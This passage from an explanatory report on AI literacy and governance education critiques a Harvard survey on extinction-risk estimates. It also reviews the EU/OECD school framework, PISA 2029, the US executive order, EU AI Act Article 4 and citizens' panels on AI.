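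Kestin and Soares use a likelihood ratio to test whether the changes were random. It compares how well two explanations predict the results:

LR = *p*ᵘ(1 − *p*)ᵈ / 0.5ᵘ⁺ᵈ

Here *u* is the number of people who raised their estimates, *d* is the number who lowered them, and *p* is *u*/(*u* + *d*). The denominator of the ratio assumes that people who changed their answers were equally likely to move either way. With 29 rises and six falls, the ratio is about 3,700 to 1. That is strong evidence that estimates tended to rise, but it doesn't show why. Some people may have found the arguments convincing, while others may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Anonymity reduces the pressure to please the speaker but, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, can't remove it.

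The audience was also unusual, and a less willing one might respond quite differently. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already 50% when they arrived. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although they weren't asked to assume unimpeded development. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard group agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll.

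There was no control group. News is unlikely to have changed the answers within an hour, but answering the same question twice, or spending an evening thinking about extinction, could have changed them regardless of what Soares said. A useful comparison would be a similar audience that heard an equally good speaker argue that the risk is low. If that audience's estimates fell by as much as the Harvard group's rose, people may have been agreeing with whichever speaker they heard.

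The surveys didn't test knowledge either. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among people who had heard only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they interpret as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But confidence is a poor guide to knowledge, as the AI literacy tests showed.

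All the groups began with similar estimates, but afterwards those with less exposure tended to give higher estimates than those with more. This weakly suggests that the newcomers were not moving towards the views of better-informed people. The experts were few and had classified themselves, so the difference doesn't show that the newcomers were wrong, but it makes their higher estimates harder to treat as a sign of learning.

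A survey could have used the discussion itself to test understanding. Kestin asked Soares whether language models might be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human writing. The survey could have asked people to explain that argument and the best objection to it, before the event and again a month later. Someone could do well on this test and still think extinction unlikely. Without such a test, the Harvard results are evidence that people were persuaded, but they don't show how much anyone understood.

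### What schools could teach

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries had commented on a draft. The final version adds classroom examples, some of which need no computer.

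The framework has 19 competences in four groups:

- **Engage with AI** covers recognising AI, checking its output and thinking about its effects.
- **Create with AI** covers using AI for creative work while keeping control of the result.
- **Manage AI** covers deciding which tasks to give to AI and which to leave to people.
- **Shape AI** covers how people could improve AI systems so that they reflect human values.

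The OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026, German edition) distinguishes AI literacy from the ability to use AI tools. Using a chatbot doesn't by itself teach someone how it works. The edition also cites research in which students who used AI sometimes handed in better work without learning anything lasting.

Much of the AILit Framework is about AI's effects on society. Five of the 11 competences in its first two groups deal mainly with effects beyond the user: recommendation systems, energy use, bias, ethical trade-offs and copyright. In one advanced lesson, pupils study how social media recommendations affected public understanding of an issue and might influence voting. In another, they research how data centres affect different communities and identify policies for responsible development.

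The data centre lesson comes closest to governance, but none of the 11 competences covers who can order an audit or how an incident report works. They don't mention extinction or loss of control of AI either. A pupil could master all 11 and be well prepared to question a chatbot's answer but still unable to follow a debate on the FRONTIER Act.

A teacher could close some of that gap by adapting an existing activity. In one of the framework's lessons, the teacher names everyday tasks and pupils walk to a corner of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choice and can switch if someone convinces them. For a lesson on governance, the corners could be marked "company", "regulator", "court" and "voters", and the teacher could ask who should decide whether a company may release a model that its own staff consider dangerous.

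Under the framework, pupils should also avoid phrases such as "AI thinks" and describe AI as a non-human tool that produces outputs from patterns in data. This could correct the belief that a friendly chatbot cares about its user, but it could also reinforce the mistaken belief that only a conscious or hostile system can be dangerous. Teachers could prevent this with an example such as the Hugging Face attack.

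The home page of the AILit Framework lists "anxiety and misconceptions" about AI's role in daily life among the barriers to AI literacy. Supporters and critics of extinction warnings could both object to this treatment of fear. Some anxiety comes from misconceptions and some from accurate information. A teacher giving a neutral lesson would ask pupils what evidence supports a particular fear and what would reduce the danger, without trying to make them more or less afraid.

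Many teachers would need training first. In the OECD's 2024 survey, about one teacher in three used AI, and three in four said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it, according to the OECD and European Union. Nearly 40% had received some training on AI. Training in planning lessons with a chatbot wouldn't necessarily help teachers explain how governments regulate AI.

### The 2029 PISA test

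PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run the test, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. Students will work in simulated online environments with social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*.

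The published plan is still a first draft. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on dangers young people may face online, such as misinformation, invasion of privacy, identity theft, cyberbullying and grooming. In the sample task, students receive instructions through a chat tool, examine a news website and search for other sources. These skills are useful to someone reading a headline about AI that is too alarming or too reassuring.

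Under the draft, students should also consider the economic, political and regulatory settings in which companies build AI, and how the industry's interests influence its products. That could lead to good questions about governance, such as who benefits when a company writes its own safety rules. But a student could do well on the sample task without knowing what any regulator does.

PISA could show which countries' students perform best, but not, by itself, whether an AI course was the reason. Countries that adopt the framework early may also have better-trained teachers or more computers. To find out whether the lessons work, an education authority could introduce them in randomly chosen schools a year before the rest and test students in both groups.

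### American schools

In the United States, states and school districts decide what pupils learn, and federal law bars the Department of Education from dictating the curriculum. The federal government can still influence schools through grants and publicity. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI education that created a White House task force and a national AI competition for students. It also directed agencies to give AI more priority in teacher training and to seek partnerships with companies, universities and non-profits on teaching materials.

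The order mainly aims to prepare workers and keep the United States ahead in AI. It calls for AI literacy and critical thinking, but sets out no lessons on regulators, liability or catastrophic risk. The European framework covers AI's effects on society much more fully, but neither document systematically introduces pupils to AI governance. An American teacher could still cover the subject in a civics class, for instance by having pupils compare their own state's AI laws with Illinois's.

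Partnerships with AI companies can give schools expertise and free materials, but the companies also want to sell products and influence laws. A district could use a company's explanation of how language models work and get its material on regulation elsewhere.

### The European duty to support AI literacy

The EU weakened its AI literacy rule for workplaces, Article 4 of the AI Act, in 2026. The earlier version required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do what they could to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The amended law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

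Under the new Article 4, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these organisations "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". The duty extends to other people who operate AI systems for them. The measures have to take account of:

- those people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training;
- the setting in which they will use the system;
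- the people on whom they will use it.

Under the article, organisations don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Commission and national governments must help organisations, especially smaller firms, and the Commission must publish practical examples. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which coordinates national authorities, must recommend common objectives.

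In the law's introduction, EU lawmakers said they made the change because strict duties didn't suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller ones. Those are reasonable objections to making a bakery with one chatbot follow the same training programme as a bank. But an organisation can now comply by offering training, whether or not anyone learns from it.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act does little for people outside the workplace. A hospital that uses AI to sort scans has to support the radiologists who work with it and consider the patients when planning the training, but it doesn't have to teach the patients anything. The duty may make some AI systems safer to use, but it is a weak way to prepare voters to choose between policies such as audits and bans.

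### Courses for adults

One of the best-known AI courses for the general public is Elements of AI, which the University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor launched in 2018. The free online course first aimed to teach the basics to 1% of Finland's population. More than a million people worldwide have since signed up.

Sign-ups show interest, but many people who start an online course never finish. About 3% of participants finished the online courses that Harvard and MIT offered in 2017–18, compared with nearly half of those who had paid for a certificate. Many of those who didn't pay may only have wanted to browse, and Elements of AI could have a higher completion rate because it is written for beginners. Still, a government that pays for such a course should ask how many people passed as well as how many enrolled.

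Passing a test at the end of a course doesn't prove that people learned from it, because some knew the answers before they started. A better evaluation tests people before and after. Siu-Cheung Kong and colleagues did this with 120 university students from different subjects in Hong Kong, who took a short course on machine learning. Their scores on a test of AI concepts rose. The study had no control group, and the students had volunteered, so adults with less education or less interest might gain less.

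The course covered how AI works, which is only part of what a voter needs to know. Elements of AI goes further, with a final chapter on bias, privacy, work and fake images. As first published, that chapter also dismissed runaway superintelligence as unrealistic. Many scientists who signed the 2023 extinction statement would disagree. An adult course on AI risk should present the question as unresolved and give the best arguments on each side, because learners tend to trust a university to tell them what experts know.

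A course could teach governance cheaply with documents that already exist. Learners might read two pages of a company's safety framework, list the company's promises, and decide whether the Illinois audit would detect a broken one. The course could end by testing them on a new case. Someone who can do this exercise has learned something useful for a public hearing, whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

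### Two kinds of citizens' panel

A small citizens' panel took place in Britain in autumn 2023, during the week of the AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data, a British campaign group that wants communities to have more say over data and AI, organised the People's Panel on AI in four stages:

1. **Selection.** The organisers used random selection to recruit 11 members of the public with a mix of backgrounds.
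2. **Evidence.** The members attended the AI Fringe, a series of talks in London by researchers, companies and campaigners, and questioned some of the speakers.
3. **Deliberation.** Facilitators helped the members discuss what they had heard and what they wanted to happen.
4. **Recommendations.** The members called for a global body to govern AI, a greater role for citizens in British decisions and training for workers whose jobs AI would change.

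The panel shows that people without technical training can produce sensible advice about AI in a few days. It can't show how opinion in Britain would change if everyone had the same chance to learn, because it was so small that each member made up 9% of it. No minister had commissioned the panel, so nobody in government had promised to respond to its advice.

The deliberative poll, developed by James Fishkin of Stanford University, is better at measuring changes of opinion. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, and divide them into small groups. The groups discuss the issues and agree on questions for experts with opposing views. Participants then answer the survey again. In the best versions, a control group answers the survey both times without taking part in the discussions.

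These polls can change opinions substantially, even on divisive subjects. In 2019, about 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national policy. Support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return fell from about 80% to about 40%. Support among Democrats for a $15 minimum wage fell from about 80% to about 60%.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab applied the method to AI chatbots, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, most participants thought it was acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans and use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. These answers are useful to a company that designs chatbots, but the organizers didn't ask whether anyone should build superintelligence, and Meta remained free to decide how to use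 the results.

### Objections to citizens' panels

Panels are expensive for the number of people they teach. France spent more than €5 million on a climate convention of 150 citizens in 2019 and 2020, or over €33,000 per citizen. Including 1% of British adults would take about 5,500 panels of 100 people. Supporters reply that the purpose is to find out what a cross-section of the public would think after proper study, and that officials can use the result without teaching everyone. The cost may also be small compared with that of a bad law. An online panel is cheaper, though its members may find it harder to get to know and trust one another.

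The choice of experts is a more serious problem for AI than for many other subjects. A panel that heard only from Yudkowsky and Soares would probably recommend something different from one that heard only from Narayanan and Kapoor. Organisers could let each side choose an equal number of speakers and let panel members call their own. They could also run two panels on the same question with different speakers. If both reached similar recommendations, officials would have less reason to suspect that the organisers had determined the result.

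Even a fair and well-funded panel may have no influence. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on almost all of the French convention's proposals "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them, and members rated its response poorly. In Ireland, by contrast, a citizens' assembly of 99 people and a chair recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum, and 66% of voters approved the change in 2018. The Irish assembly had advantages over the AI panels because parliament had asked for its advice on a specific legal question and the constitution required a public vote.

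An AI panel could start in a similar way. For example, before the compulsory Illinois audits begin, a state agency could ask a panel what auditors should tell the public. The agency could promise in advance to accept or reject each recommendation within 90 days and explain why. Members would then know that the agency had to answer them, and other residents could judge its reasons.
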